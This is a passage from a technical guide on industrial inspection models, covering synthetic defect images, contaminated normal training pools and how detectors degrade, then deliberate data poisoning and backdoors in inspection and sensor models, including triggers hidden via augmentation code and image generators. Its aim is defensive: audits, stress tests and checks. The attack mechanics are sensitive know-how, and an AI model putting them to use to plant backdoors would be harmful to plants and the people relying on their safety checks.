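An inspector also needs to review a random sample of the masks by outlining each defect before seeing the software's mask. If a crack is 3 pixels wide and its mask is 20 pixels wide and equally long, the mask covers the entire crack, but 85% of the pixels it marks show sound metal. This is acceptable for a model that classifies whole photographs but not for one trained on small patches, because some patches labelled NOK will contain no crack. If the inspector finds no defect, the label is false and the picture must be removed. A defect outside the mask means the generator damaged an area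 labelled as sound.

Asking people whether the pictures look real is a weaker check. In *MIRAGE* (2026), 31 participants cast 1,550 votes in blinded comparisons of real and generated defects. People can spot obvious fakes this way, but they may overlook a slight loss of sharpness that a network detects easily.

The last step, which takes the most computing, is to train the detector with several ratios of synthetic to real pictures. Engineers keep all the real training pictures and add 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 5 times as many synthetic ones. Every run should have the same number of training steps, so that larger sets don't also get longer training, and each ratio needs several random seeds. Engineers choose the ratio using real validation parts, then use the test set only once, to evaluate that choice. If real defects are very scarce, comparison with a run on the few real pictures alone shows what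 the synthetic ones contribute.

If the miss rate falls at a moderate ratio and rises again at a higher one, the extra pictures have begun to outweigh the real ones, and the plant should use the moderate ratio. If the miss rate falls only for scratches, the plant should leave out the synthetic cracks. If average precision improves but the detector finds fewer defects at its fixed threshold, as happened with Güğül and colleagues' synthetic-only set, the engineers need to set a new threshold on real parts before comparing the models again. If no ratio improves on the real pictures alone by more than the variation between seeds, the plant gains more from collecting ten more cracked parts than from generating a thousand more pictures.

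## Measuring the effect of wrong labels and defects in the normal data

Even carefully altered or generated samples depend on someone having correctly labeled the originals as good or defective. For an anomaly detector, a single "good" label covers the whole pool of normal training data. *BAAF* (2026), which adapts such detectors to impure training data, warns that if the pool contains defects, the detector will probably miss similar ones in use.

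### How defects get into the normal pool

On an inspection line, defects probably get into the normal data most often because nobody noticed them. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which human inspectors missed up to 25% of some defect types. Published data have the same problem. *SoftPatch+* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports small scratches in many of the supposedly clean training images of BTAD, a public inspection benchmark, mostly on one of its three products.

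In process data, faults are often known but recorded at the wrong time. Suppose a pump fails for two hours and the maintenance log runs one hour late. The first hour of the failure is then labelled normal. At one record a second, that puts 3,600 faulty records into the normal pool, or 0.6% of a week's data. Merging exports can also add faulty records to the pool, for example when an engineer joins a file from a week of fault tests to the production archive and loses the column that marked the tests.

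When recordings are cut into windows, the share of windows containing a fault can be much larger than the share of faulty readings. If every hundredth reading is faulty, 1% of the readings are bad, but every window of 100 readings contains one. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports that about 74% of the training windows in one public benchmark contain anomalies. In another benchmark, 122 of the 259 series have anomalies in their training part.

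A detector that retrains itself on parts it has passed can also contaminate its own pool, which a later section covers.

### A nearest-neighbour score worked by hand

KNN, one of the simplest anomaly detectors, stores the normal pool and measures the distance from a new sample to its fifth-nearest neighbour in that pool. Suppose each motor recording has two scaled values, vibration and temperature. The pool holds five healthy recordings at (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1.5, 1.5), and the alarm threshold is 2.

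A new healthy recording at (1.5, 1) is 1.12 from its fifth-nearest neighbour, so it passes. A faulty one at (6, 5) is 5.00 from the nearest healthy recording and 6.40 from the fifth-nearest, so it sets off the alarm. The table shows the effect of adding recordings of the same fault to the pool.

| Faulty recordings in the pool | Distances to the five nearest neighbours | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
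| None | 5.00, 5.66, 5.70, 5.83, 6.40 | 6.40 | Alarm |
| Four | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 5.00 | 5.00 | Alarm |
| Five | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.50 | Pass |

The detector still works with four similar faults in the pool, but with five, the faulty recording looks more normal than the healthy one. Adding more healthy recordings would not help, because the five faulty neighbours would still be the closest. For this kind of detector, the number of similar defects therefore matters more than their percentage of the pool.

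Faulty recordings in the normal data do less harm when their faults differ. If five such recordings lie far apart, a new fault has at most one or two of them as close neighbours, so its anomaly score stays high.

### Eleven detectors on water-treatment data

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect on eleven detectors. They used SWaT, a data set from a water-treatment testbed, with 449,919 records of 44 process variables. About 12% of the records date from attacks on the plant. The detectors trained on normal records only, and the researchers then contaminated this pool in three ways:

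- Random injection added attack records chosen at random and treated them as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection added the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise left the pool the same size but added small random errors to some of its normal records.

The number of added or altered records was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean pool. After each training run, the researchers chose a new threshold on clean, labelled validation data and applied it to a clean test set. They repeated everything with three random seeds. The last column of the table gives each detector's largest fall in F1 over all twelve combinations.

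| Detector | What its score measures | Clean F1 | Clean miss rate | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 consecutive records | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| LOF | Density of the data around a record, compared with its neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| ABOD | Variation in the angles to nearby records | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one record | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
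| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| HBOS | Rarity of each reading taken separately | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| CBLOF | Distance from the main clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random cuts needed to isolate a record | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
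| MCD | Distance from a centre calculated without the outliers | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Random injection caused most of the loss in F1. Adding just 1% lowered F1 from 0.876 to 0.398 for LOF, from 0.848 to 0.335 for KNN, from 0.874 to 0.305 for ABOD and from 0.881 to 0.440 for the LSTM autoencoder. The plain autoencoder's F1 fell more gradually, to 0.566 at 10%. In their worst conditions, LOF, KNN and ABOD had an F1 of 0.20 to 0.22, compared with 0.22 for a detector that flagged every record in these data as an attack.

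Similarity-targeted injection often did less harm at low budgets, but LOF, KNN and ABOD failed under it as the budget grew. The detectors may already have tended to miss the attack records closest to the normal average, so adding those records to the pool would change little at first.

PCA, HBOS and the isolation forest lost at most 0.045. Their scores summarise the whole pool, so a small group of bad records has little effect on them. Each tree in the isolation forest, for example, is built from only 256 records. With 1% injected, two or three of these are attack records, usually too few to form a cluster that looks normal.

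PCA, HBOS and the isolation forest were more stable, but on clean data they missed 31% to 42% of the attack records, while LOF missed 14%. A plant that was certain its normal pool was clean would do better with LOF. At 1% random injection, however, even the isolation forest, with an F1 of at least 0.733, was far better than LOF. A plant therefore cannot choose a detector from a ranking on clean data unless it also knows roughly how clean its own pool is.

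### Limits of the water-treatment results

The validation data were uncontaminated and included labelled attacks, but few factories have such data. If a late clock puts fault records among the normal ones in the training data, it probably does the same in the validation and test data. The engineers would then choose a threshold that lets those faults pass, and the test would count each missed fault as correct.

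Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, so records from neighbouring moments ended up in both the training and test sets. This probably exaggerates the fall for LOF and KNN. On clean data, a normal test record has similar records in the normal pool, which keeps false alarms low. After injection, an attack record in the test set also has similar records in the pool, which makes it harder to detect. The 1% budget is about 2,770 attack records, or one in 20 of all attack records in the data, so an attack lasting 600 records would contribute about 30 to the normal pool.

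The LSTM autoencoder's data were split by time, which is stricter than the random split used for the other detectors, but its injected records came from those detectors' training fold. That fold covers the whole attack period, including the half used to test the LSTM. Some of the attacks it missed may therefore have been in its training data as normal records.

The mild effect of feature noise is weak evidence about the effect of faulty sensors. The study tested only one strength of noise, 15% of each variable's standard deviation. Adding it to every record would have widened the spread of the readings by only about 1%. The study also did not test lasting offsets, such as a sensor that reads two degrees too high for a month.

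Tuning was also uneven across detectors. The researchers tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM version, and chose among the shortlisted ones partly by their performance under similarity-targeted injection. Most of the other detectors kept settings close to the defaults. All the results come from one testbed, and none of the contamination was optimised against a particular detector.

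### Poisoning PCA on purpose

Optimised poisoning of the training data can defeat anomaly detectors based on principal component analysis (PCA). Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, poisoned PCA detectors that monitored network traffic. Such a detector finds the few directions in which normal data vary most and raises an alarm when a sample lies far from them. An intruder can therefore try to add variation to the training data in the direction of a future attack, so that the attack looks normal.

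Whether attack records in the normal data make PCA miss later attacks depends partly on how far those records lie from the rest. Suppose normal data have a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in another, and PCA keeps only the first. If 1% of the pool consists of attack records that lie 10 units out in the second direction, they add about 0.01 × 10² = 1 to its variance, raising it to about 2. PCA still keeps the first direction and detects the attack. If the records lie 30 units out, they add about 9, raising the variance to about 10. PCA then keeps the second direction instead of the first, and later attacks in that direction raise no alarm.

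The group's earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), gives figures for a US research network. The simulated intruder added traffic to the links along one route during the week before the attack. An average increase of 10% on those links raised the detector's miss rate from 4% to 24%, and an increase of 4% doubled the original rate. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues report in *Integrity Attack Case Study* (2019) that estimating the directions more robustly protected the detector. Keeping more directions did not.

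The mechanism is the same for any PCA detector, whether it monitors network traffic or factory data. PCA's stability in the SWaT tests therefore supports its use against clerical errors, such as lost labels and clocks that run late, but it is not evidence that PCA protects against someone who chooses the training records.

### Defective images in the normal pool

PatchCore, a widely used image detector, works much like the nearest-neighbour example. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a version in which a pretrained network turns each image into 784 patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. A memory bank stores patches from normal images. For a new image, the software measures how far each patch is from its nearest entries in the bank, and the farthest patch determines the image's score.

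Two or three hundred training images give about 200,000 patches, so this version stores only 1% of them, chosen so that no training patch lies far from a stored one. This covers the data well with few patches, but it also favours unusual ones. A scratch is almost sure to be stored because no other patch resembles it, whereas an ordinary patch of undamaged metal has thousands of near-duplicates and is unlikely to be chosen.

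In *What Remains Normal?*, Chae, Wang and Qin (2026) measured this preference in an experiment on leather. They added normal patches from defective images to the candidates. Patches right beside a defect made up 0.23% of the candidates but 2.68% of the patches selected, nearly twelve times as much.

Baitieva and colleagues at Intel and the car-parts supplier Valeo replaced 4%, 8% and 16% of the normal training images with defective ones. The images covered 15 product categories, and the defects were either real production defects or modelled on them. The table gives the AUROC for detecting defective images and, in separate rows, a score for how well the model locates the defect, both out of 100.

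| Detector | Task | Clean | 4% | 8% | 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Detection | 89.2 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 84.7 |
| PatchCore | Localisation | 91.4 | 81.9 | 81.1 | 79.7 |
| RD4AD | Detection | 87.5 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| RD4AD | Localisation | 92.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| SimpleNet | Detection | 80.4 | 76.2 | 72.2 | 68.8 |
| SimpleNet | Localisation | 82.9 | 79.3 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| DRÆM | Detection | 74.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
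| DRÆM | Localisation | 76.8 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| InReaCh | Detection | 71.6 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 78.5 |
| InReaCh | Localisation | 75.4 | 77.4 | 77.0 | 77.4 |

PatchCore's detection score fell by 4.5 points and its localisation score by 11.7, with most of the drop at the first 4%. An image can still score high if one part of a defect looks unfamiliar, even when the memory bank covers the rest. RD4AD trains one network to reproduce another's features for normal parts, and its localisation score barely fell.

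InReaCh is designed for impure data and keeps only patches that recur across images. Its detection score unexpectedly rose by seven points when the researchers added defects to the normal data. The defects came from the test set, so if the researchers then left them out of the test, each contamination level was tested on a different set of images, which might explain the rise. InReaCh still scored below PatchCore at every level.

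### When the same defect comes back

A loss of 4.5 points at 16% contamination is small compared with the SWaT results. Much of the difference may depend on whether the defects in the pool resemble those in the test set. Wang and colleagues tested this on MVTec AD by adding defective images to the normal pool until they made up 10% of it. When they removed those images from the test set, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 98.4%, close to its 98.9% with a clean pool. Its AUROC was only 77.8% when the images stayed in the test set and the pool contained slightly rotated and shifted copies of them.

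The second test is harsh because the pool contains near-copies of the defects the detector must find. Wang and colleagues defend it by arguing that defects on a production line often look alike. This is true of the marks a nicked stamping tool leaves on every part, but much less true of accidental scratches. A plant should expect a result between those of the two tests, closer to the lower one for defects that a tool or machine repeats.

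An average over all defect types can hide the effect of defects in the normal data. If the normal data contains 20 parts with the same tool mark, the detector may miss almost every later part with that mark and still find scratches and dents as well as before.

### What filtering recovers

Filtering methods try to remove defects from the pool without anyone labelling them. SoftPatch compares patches from the same position in all training images and gives each an outlier score based on how isolated it is. It deletes the 15% with the highest scores before building the memory bank. It weights the remaining doubtful patches so that anything matching them gets a higher anomaly score. SoftPatch+ combines the outlier score with a second one, based on a Gaussian distribution fitted at each position.

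The table shows the detection AUROC on MVTec AD in the harsh test, where copies of the test defects are in the pool.

| Method | 10% defective | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 77.8% | 54.3% | 36.8% | 24.2% |
| SoftPatch, deleting whole images | 93.5% | 75.1% | 58.6% | 44.8% |
| SoftPatch, deleting patches | 98.0% | 96.9% | 94.1% | 89.6% |
| SoftPatch+, deleting patches | 97.6% | 97.7% | 97.4% | 94.7% |

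Without filtering, AUROC falls below 50%, which means defective parts mostly score as more normal than good ones. The pool contains near-copies of the defects but no copies of the good test parts.

Deleting patches works better than deleting images because most of a defective image shows sound material. When Chae and colleagues added normal patches from defective images to PatchCore-style memory banks, a measure of localisation rose from 73.3 to 77.0, with almost no change in detection. Nearly all of the gain came from patches beside the defects. However, they used exact outlines of the defects to select these patches, and a plant with such outlines would not need an automatic filter.

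Filtering lowers the score only slightly when the contaminating defects do not recur. On VisA, a larger benchmark, with 8% contamination and no shared defects, PatchCore scored 94.4% and SoftPatch 93.7%. Again, the average is a poor predictor of the result for a single product. Wang and colleagues warn that the normal-distribution score can mark a small group of normal samples as outliers. In the example plant, the filter could remove the second supplier's duller castings from the training data, and the detector would then reject similar castings on the line.

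Another approach keeps every sample but gives suspicious ones less influence. Das and Bhuyan (2026), in *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination*, reduce the weight of samples that the model fits badly and add ten real, labelled defects per product. With 10%, 15% and 20% contamination on MVTec AD, their method reached AUROCs of 95.7%, 94.7% and 92.9%. PatchCore, which cannot use labelled defects, fell from 80.5% to 68.8%. A fairer comparison is with ADL, the earlier method they built on, which reweights samples without using real defects. It fell from 92.4% to 87.3%. The new method's advantage over ADL grew from about 3 to 6 points, though part of it comes from the new way it combines scores.

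Published figures for the same detector can differ widely. At 10% contamination on MVTec AD, PaDiM, another image detector, scored 69.4% in Das and Bhuyan's tests and 85.0% in the harsher of two tests by Wang and colleagues. The two groups prepared the contaminating images differently. A plant therefore has to measure its own performance loss, starting with the number of wrong labels.

### Auditing the labels

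Double labelling means that a second inspector labels a random sample of parts without seeing the first inspector's answers. The overlap between the two also gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose both inspect 3,000 unsorted housings from the example plant. The first finds 12 defective parts, the second finds ten, and eight are the same. The first inspector therefore found eight of the second's ten, or about 80%. If that rate applies to all defects, the total is

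12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together the inspectors found 14, so they probably both missed one. This estimate assumes their mistakes are independent, but faint cracks are hard for everybody to see, so the true number is likely to be higher.

After a first sort that catches 80% of defects, about ten remain in a normal pool of 10,000 parts, and random checks are a slow way to find them. If the second inspector checks 300 parts and finds no defects, up to 1% of the pool could still be defective, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 parts and finding no defects.

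Engineers can find more of the errors by checking the most suspicious labels first:

1. Divide the pool into five groups. Keep each physical unit in one group, and preferably each production day or steel coil.
2. Train a detector on four groups and score the fifth. Repeat until every sample has a score from a detector that did not train on it.
3. Sort the samples by score and have an inspector examine the top 200 or so.
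4. For a supervised detector, sort instead by how strongly the model disagrees with the stored label, and check OK and NOK labels separately.

Grouping by day or coil matters because the detector can learn a repeated defect as normal. If one tool mark appears in all five groups, the detector is always trained on it, and none of the marked parts comes near the top of the list. If the tool was damaged on one day only, grouping by day puts all the marked parts in one group, so a detector trained on the other four has not learned the mark as normal.

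Running two detectors of different types, such as PCA and KNN, also helps. The SWaT results suggest that PCA will be less affected by errors already in the pool, while KNN may detect smaller deviations when the defects are few and different from each other.

*IMPACT* (2026), a method for time series, instead ranks training samples by influence, an estimate of how much each sample changes the model's errors. It then automatically relabels the suspect samples as anomalies and trains on them. In a factory, an inspector should confirm each change, because the top of any such list will also contain rare but good parts, which should stay in the pool. Confirmed defects can move to the defect archive, where a supervised detector can use them.

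Engineers can rarely check vibration recordings by eye, but they can compare the times in the maintenance log with a second record, such as the motor's current, which drops to zero when a fitter stops the machine. They can also exclude a margin of data around each event. If nobody knows when a bearing began to wear, engineers should keep the whole uncertain period out of the normal data.

### The contamination stress test

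The audit gives an upper limit on contamination. A stress test shows whether the detector can tolerate that much. Engineers deliberately add known defects to the normal pool and watch the miss rate:

1. Start with a pool that two inspectors have checked.
2. Take real defects of one type and divide them by physical unit. One part will contaminate the pool and the other will test the detector.
3. Add the first part in steps, for example 0, 4, 8, 20 and 40 defects in a pool of 4,000 parts, and train a new detector at each step with several random seeds.
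4. At each step, set the threshold so that 1% of a separate set of checked good parts raise an alarm.
5. Plot the miss rate for the added defect type and, as a separate line, for the other types.
6. Repeat with the filtering method switched on, if the plant plans to use one.

The plot should show the miss rate because it is hard to tell from AUROC how many defective parts a detector would miss. On VAD, a set of real production images, PatchCore had an AUROC of 88.0%. Baitieva and colleagues calculated that if the plant allowed the detector to miss 2% of the defective parts, it could pass only 16.5% of the good ones.

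Suppose the test for scratches gives the following results, with 60 scratched and 60 dented housings in the test set.

| Scratched parts added to the pool | Share of the pool | Scratches missed | Dents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 3 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| 8 | 0.2% | 5 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 15 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| 40 | 1% | 31 of 60 | 7 of 60 |

The detector tolerates scratches on 0.1% of the parts in its normal data, but at 1% it misses half the scratches it should detect. An audit of 300 parts cannot rule out a 1% rate, so the plant would have to check about 3,000, use a detector less sensitive to scratched parts in the normal data, or test whether filtering that data reduces the effect. If the real pool is larger than the one in the test, engineers should compare the number of scratched parts as well as the percentage, because twenty similar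 scratches may do as much harm in a pool of 40,000 as in one of 4,000.

Engineers can run the same test on a supervised detector by changing the labels of some known defects from NOK to OK. A later section describes what happens when an attacker changes such labels in steel inspection.

A flat curve is reassuring only if the miss rate starts low. If the original pool already contains enough scratched parts to make the detector miss scratches, the miss rate is high from the first step, and adding 40 more scratched parts does not change it. Engineers can check for this by training another detector on a few hundred parts that they have examined under magnification. If it finds many more scratches than the detector trained on the full pool, that pool probably still contains scratched parts.

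## What deliberate poisoning can do to inspection and sensor models

An attacker changes training data in secret and can choose the most harmful changes, unlike engineers running a stress test. How much the attacker achieves depends on their goal and which parts of training they control.

### Goals of an attack

Some attackers only want to make a model worse. The simplest way is label flipping. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes this as changing the labels but not the data. It cites an experiment in which deep networks learned random labels with no training errors but failed on new data, so a low training error does not show that the labels are right. Testing the model on correctly labelled parts does reveal the damage. If false labels raise the example plant's miss rate from 10% to 40%, engineers will see the increase unless the attacker could also change the test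 labels.

A targeted error is harder to find, because the model gives a wrong answer only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Shafahi, Huang and Najibi (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, caused such errors without any false labels. One added image was enough when the victim adapted a pretrained network, as many plants do, but the attack needed about 50 when the victim trained the whole network. In *MetaPoison* (2020), correctly labelled poison images also worked against networks trained from scratch and against Google's AutoML, a commercial training service. The attacker needs no access to the camera once the model is in use, and a malicious insider could plant the images. Still, an attack on one particular image is of limited use in inspection, because each part produces a new photograph. It may suit sensor data better, because recordings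 from one motor can look alike for months.

A backdoor affects any input that carries the trigger. Researchers measure it by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the answer the attacker chose, and by the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger (clean accuracy). Suppose four of the example plant's 100 daily defects are cracked castings from one supplier, and somebody marks those castings with the trigger for a backdoor that works 90% of the time. The detector would normally miss 0.4 of them a day but now misses 3.6. Its total misses rise from 10 a day to 13.2. The detector still misses 10% of defects on an ordinary test set, because that set contains no triggers.

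### What the attacker has to control

*Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of attacker: one who runs the whole training process, one who can only add poisoned data to someone else's training set, and one who alters a finished model. A factory needs a longer list, because contractors and software suppliers control other parts of the work.

| Attacker controls | Who could have that control in a factory |
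|---|---|
| Labels | Labelling contractor, or anyone with an inspector's login |
| Training images or recordings | Anyone who can write to the data server |
| The whole training run | Outside company that trains the model |
| The finished model | Anyone who can replace the model file |
| Augmentation code | Maintainer of the library |
| Image generator | Whoever published the generator |

To use a backdoor, somebody must also put the trigger into live inputs, for example by marking parts or changing sensor readings before they reach the model. A person who publishes a poisoned library may never come near the plant. In that case, the backdoor does nothing unless the trigger turns up by chance.

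### Changed labels and changed images in steel inspection

The most relevant evidence for a factory comes from *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), by researchers at VTT, Finland's technical research centre, and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They trained a popular object detection model, which locates and classifies defects in an image, on industrial images of steel. They poisoned either the labels or the images to make the model wrongly assess how critical a defect is, wrongly assess its size, or miss it altogether.

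Changing the labels on less than 12% of the training data could make the model seriously misjudge both size and criticality. Changing the images had little effect on accuracy, even with more than half of the samples in a class poisoned.

These two shares are not directly comparable, because the 12% refers to all the training data and the half refers to a single class. In a data set with ten equally large classes, half of one class would be only 5% of the data, so the results don't show that image poisoning would fail if it affected 12% of all the training data. Still, the attacker's small gain from altering so much of a class is reassuring.

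Reporting the wrong size for a defect can do as much harm as missing it. If a plant scraps sheets with scratches longer than 20 mm and sells the rest, it will sell a sheet with a 30 mm scratch that the model reports as 15 mm. A test that checks only whether the model found the scratch would record a success.

Checking labels is a practical defence at this scale. If 1,200 of 10,000 training images had false labels, a random sample of 300 would include about 36 of them. The reviewer should measure each defect before looking at the stored box, because a box that is a third too short can look right at a glance. But an attacker targeting one rare type of crack may need to relabel only a few dozen images, and a sample of 300 could miss them all.

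*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of sound classifiers, also suggests that rare classes are easy targets. When the target class was a small minority, the attack succeeded as often without the trigger as with it, so the false labels alone were enough to cause the errors. This makes the attack easier to detect, because ordinary test recordings would reveal those errors.

### Triggers against an anomaly detector

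Triggers worked much better in an experiment that gave the attacker more control. *BadSAD* (Cheng, Xu and Yuan, 2024) attacked DeepSAD, an image anomaly detector that learns from many unlabelled images and some labelled normal and abnormal ones. DeepSAD's network turns each image into a point. Training pulls normal images towards a centre and pushes the labelled abnormal ones away, and the distance from the centre is the anomaly score. The attacker trains the detector for the victim and can change everything, including the formula that training minimises.

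Cheng and colleagues used three public collections of small images: handwritten digits, photographs of animals and vehicles, and clothing. They treated one class at a time as normal and the others as abnormal. The trigger was a white square in each corner of the image. The table shows how many abnormal images with the trigger passed as normal.

| Attack on the training | Digits | Photographs | Clothing |
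|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27% | 2% |
| Trigger on normal images, true labels, ordinary training | 4% | 55% | 19% |
| Trigger on abnormal images, labelled normal, ordinary training | 85% | 71% | 80% |
| Trigger on normal images, true labels, training changed by the attacker | 97% | 87% | 93% |

With true labels and ordinary training, the trigger had little effect on digits and clothing, which agrees with the steel result. When a normal image with white squares is labeled "normal", the model can predict the label from the rest of the image and doesn't need to learn the squares. If the attacker puts the squares on an abnormal image and labels it normal, the model can predict that label only from the squares, so it learns them even in ordinary training. An attacker who controls the whole training run doesn't need false labels. Cheng and colleagues changed the training so that abnormal images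 stayed fairly close to normal ones, and the trigger was then enough to move them inside the threshold.

Attackers who controlled only the images therefore mostly failed, but those who controlled either the labels or the training run succeeded. The specially computed images that Shafahi and colleagues used were an exception, though they targeted single inputs.

The attack that changed the training process reduced AUROC on images without the trigger from 97.6% to 96.2% for digits, from 94.1% to 91.0% for clothing, and from 77.4% to 67.5% for photographs. A buyer ought to notice the drop for photographs, but a plant that pays another company to train its detector usually has no clean version for comparison. Lowering the alarm threshold did not help much. On digits, more than 87% of the triggered abnormal images still passed at 0.3 times the original threshold.

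Cheng and colleagues also tried two less visible triggers with false labels, one blended faintly into the image and one that warps it slightly. Both did poorly, but the published results for the two triggers are identical in 27 of the 30 normal classes. Two different triggers would be very unlikely to match so closely, so this is weak evidence that subtle triggers fail.

It is unclear how well the white squares would work on a production line. The test images were only 28 or 32 pixels wide, and none showed an industrial part. The example plant cuts each photograph into 64 patches. If its model scores every patch separately, marks in the corners of the photograph affect only four patches, and a crack in any other patch gets its usual score. To hide that crack, the attacker would have to put the mark in the same patch.

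### Backdoors in sensor models

Jiang and colleagues attacked time-series classifiers, using 13 data sets and three types of network. They poisoned 10% of the training data and limited the trigger to a tenth of the signal's range. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTime*, altered trained classifiers without access to their training data, which is model tampering rather than data poisoning. They used eight data sets and four types of network. The table shows average results, with Dong and colleagues' fixed trigger in the last row.

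| Attacker controls | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole training run | About 99% | Down 2.3 to 2.5 points |
| A tenth of the training data | 81.6% | Down 4.6 to 5.1 points |
| The finished model | 86.3% | Down from 81.8% to 73.9% |

An attacker who could only poison the data had less success and did more visible damage. At 20,000 decisions a day, a five-percentage-point drop in accuracy means 1,000 more mistakes a day. Engineers would notice the drop if it followed retraining, but if the poisoned data were there from the start, they might think the task was difficult.

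The averages in the last row include some attacks that any ordinary test would expose. On a data set with four classes, one network's accuracy fell from 100% to 25.9% while the attack success rate reached 100%, evidently because the network was assigning almost every input to the attacker's chosen class. On a set of heartbeat recordings, another network's accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 93.9%, and the trigger worked every time. A plant would not detect that attack by testing accuracy, but it could detect it by comparing the model file's hash with that of the version it accepted.

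The simplest triggers did not work well on signals. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a fixed pattern of extreme values succeeded in 43% to 62% of cases, which may be little better than chance where there are only two classes. Mains hum added to the whole recording succeeded in 64% to 81%. Factory recordings often contain some hum, so a badly shielded cable could accidentally set off a backdoor that uses hum as its trigger.

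The most effective triggers differed for every recording, and the attacker has to compute each one from the live signal. That requires access to the data between the sensor and the model. A plant can restrict this access even if it cannot prove that the model has not been poisoned.

Backdoors can also change forecasts. If staff plan repairs using a model's forecast of a motor bearing's temperature, an attacker could make the forecast stay flat while the bearing heats up. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on long forecasts in which the attacker trains the model for the victim and can later alter a few of its input variables, for instance by tampering with sensors.

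The forecasting study measured how far the forecast was from the attacker's chosen pattern, so it has no success rate to compare with those of the classifiers. The mean absolute error relative to that pattern was 0.725 for a model without a backdoor, 0.673 for an earlier attack designed for short forecasts, and 0.288 for the study's own attack. That attack raised the error on clean inputs by only 0.7%. It became weaker as forecasts grew longer, and at 720 steps ahead the distance from the pattern was 0.505, compared with 0.960 for a model without a backdoor.

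None of these studies used recordings from factory machines. The classifiers worked on data such as heartbeats, earthquakes, spoken digits and electricity use. Xiang and colleagues' power-load series come closest to industrial data, and their other series include weather and exchange rates. It is unclear how well such triggers would survive the filtering that engineers usually apply to vibration recordings.

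### Augmentation code as the carrier

Every attack described so far leaves a trace in the stored data or the model file, or depends on a dishonest trainer. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that puts the backdoor in the code that makes altered copies of the data, and leaves the data set itself clean. A plant could check the hash of every original photograph, train the model on its own computers and still end up with a backdoored model.

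Researchers have tested three ways to plant a backdoor through augmentation code. In the simplest, the code applies an ordinary transformation, such as blur, to some images and changes their labels to a class the attacker has chosen. The model then learns to assign that class to any blurred image. The second approach hides the backdoor in an image generator that produces the augmented copies. The third uses AugMix, a method that combines several simple transformations with random settings. The tampered version chooses the settings deliberately, so that training on the copies changes the model in much the same way as training on poisoned data would. The genuine method could have produced all of the same images and labels.

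| Tampered augmentation | Data | Clean accuracy, untampered | Clean accuracy, tampered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45° | Photographs | 94.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Blur | Photographs | 94.4% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Vertical flip | Photographs | 94.4% | 92.5% | 98.7% |
| CutMix | Photographs | 94.4% | 94.4% | 99.3% |
| Image generator | Digits | 99.3% | 83.3% | 99.7% |
| AugMix | Photographs | 83.8% | 79.1% | 95.8% |

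The generator and AugMix attacks lowered accuracy by several points. The generator attack did far more damage on a set of handwritten characters, where clean accuracy fell from 84% to 53% or less. Blur and rotation caused no measurable loss, and they are the most worrying triggers for a factory because they occur naturally. If a backdoor links blur to the label OK, a dirty lens could make the model pass every defect, and an attacker with access to the station could do the same just by turning the focus ring.

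Different checks suit different versions of the attack. For flips, rotation and blur, a program can check that each copy has the same label as its parent, since these transformations should never change it. This is less useful for CutMix, which mixes labels even when nobody has tampered with it. With a generator, somebody has to look at the pictures. Inspecting the pictures and labels would not reveal the AugMix attack. But the attack replaces random settings with chosen ones, so recreating copies from their recorded seeds, as described earlier, would expose it. Rance and colleagues add that the extra computation takes noticeable time and that careful reading of the code could reveal the attack.

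All of these tests again used small public images. The AugMix test was also short, with ten rounds of clean training followed by ten tampered batches. The results do not show whether the backdoor would last through weeks of further training on clean data.

### Image generators as the carrier

A plant that uses a downloaded diffusion model to make synthetic defects also has to trust the model's publisher. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on images in which one class carried a hidden trigger. The generator learned the trigger as part of that class and reproduced it in new images. The victim prompted the generator with ordinary class names, mixed the results with an equal number of real images, and trained a classifier in the normal way on the correctly labelled set.

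The table shows how often the classifier assigned real images with the trigger to the attacker's class. The ranges cover five trigger types for the small photographs and two for the larger ones.

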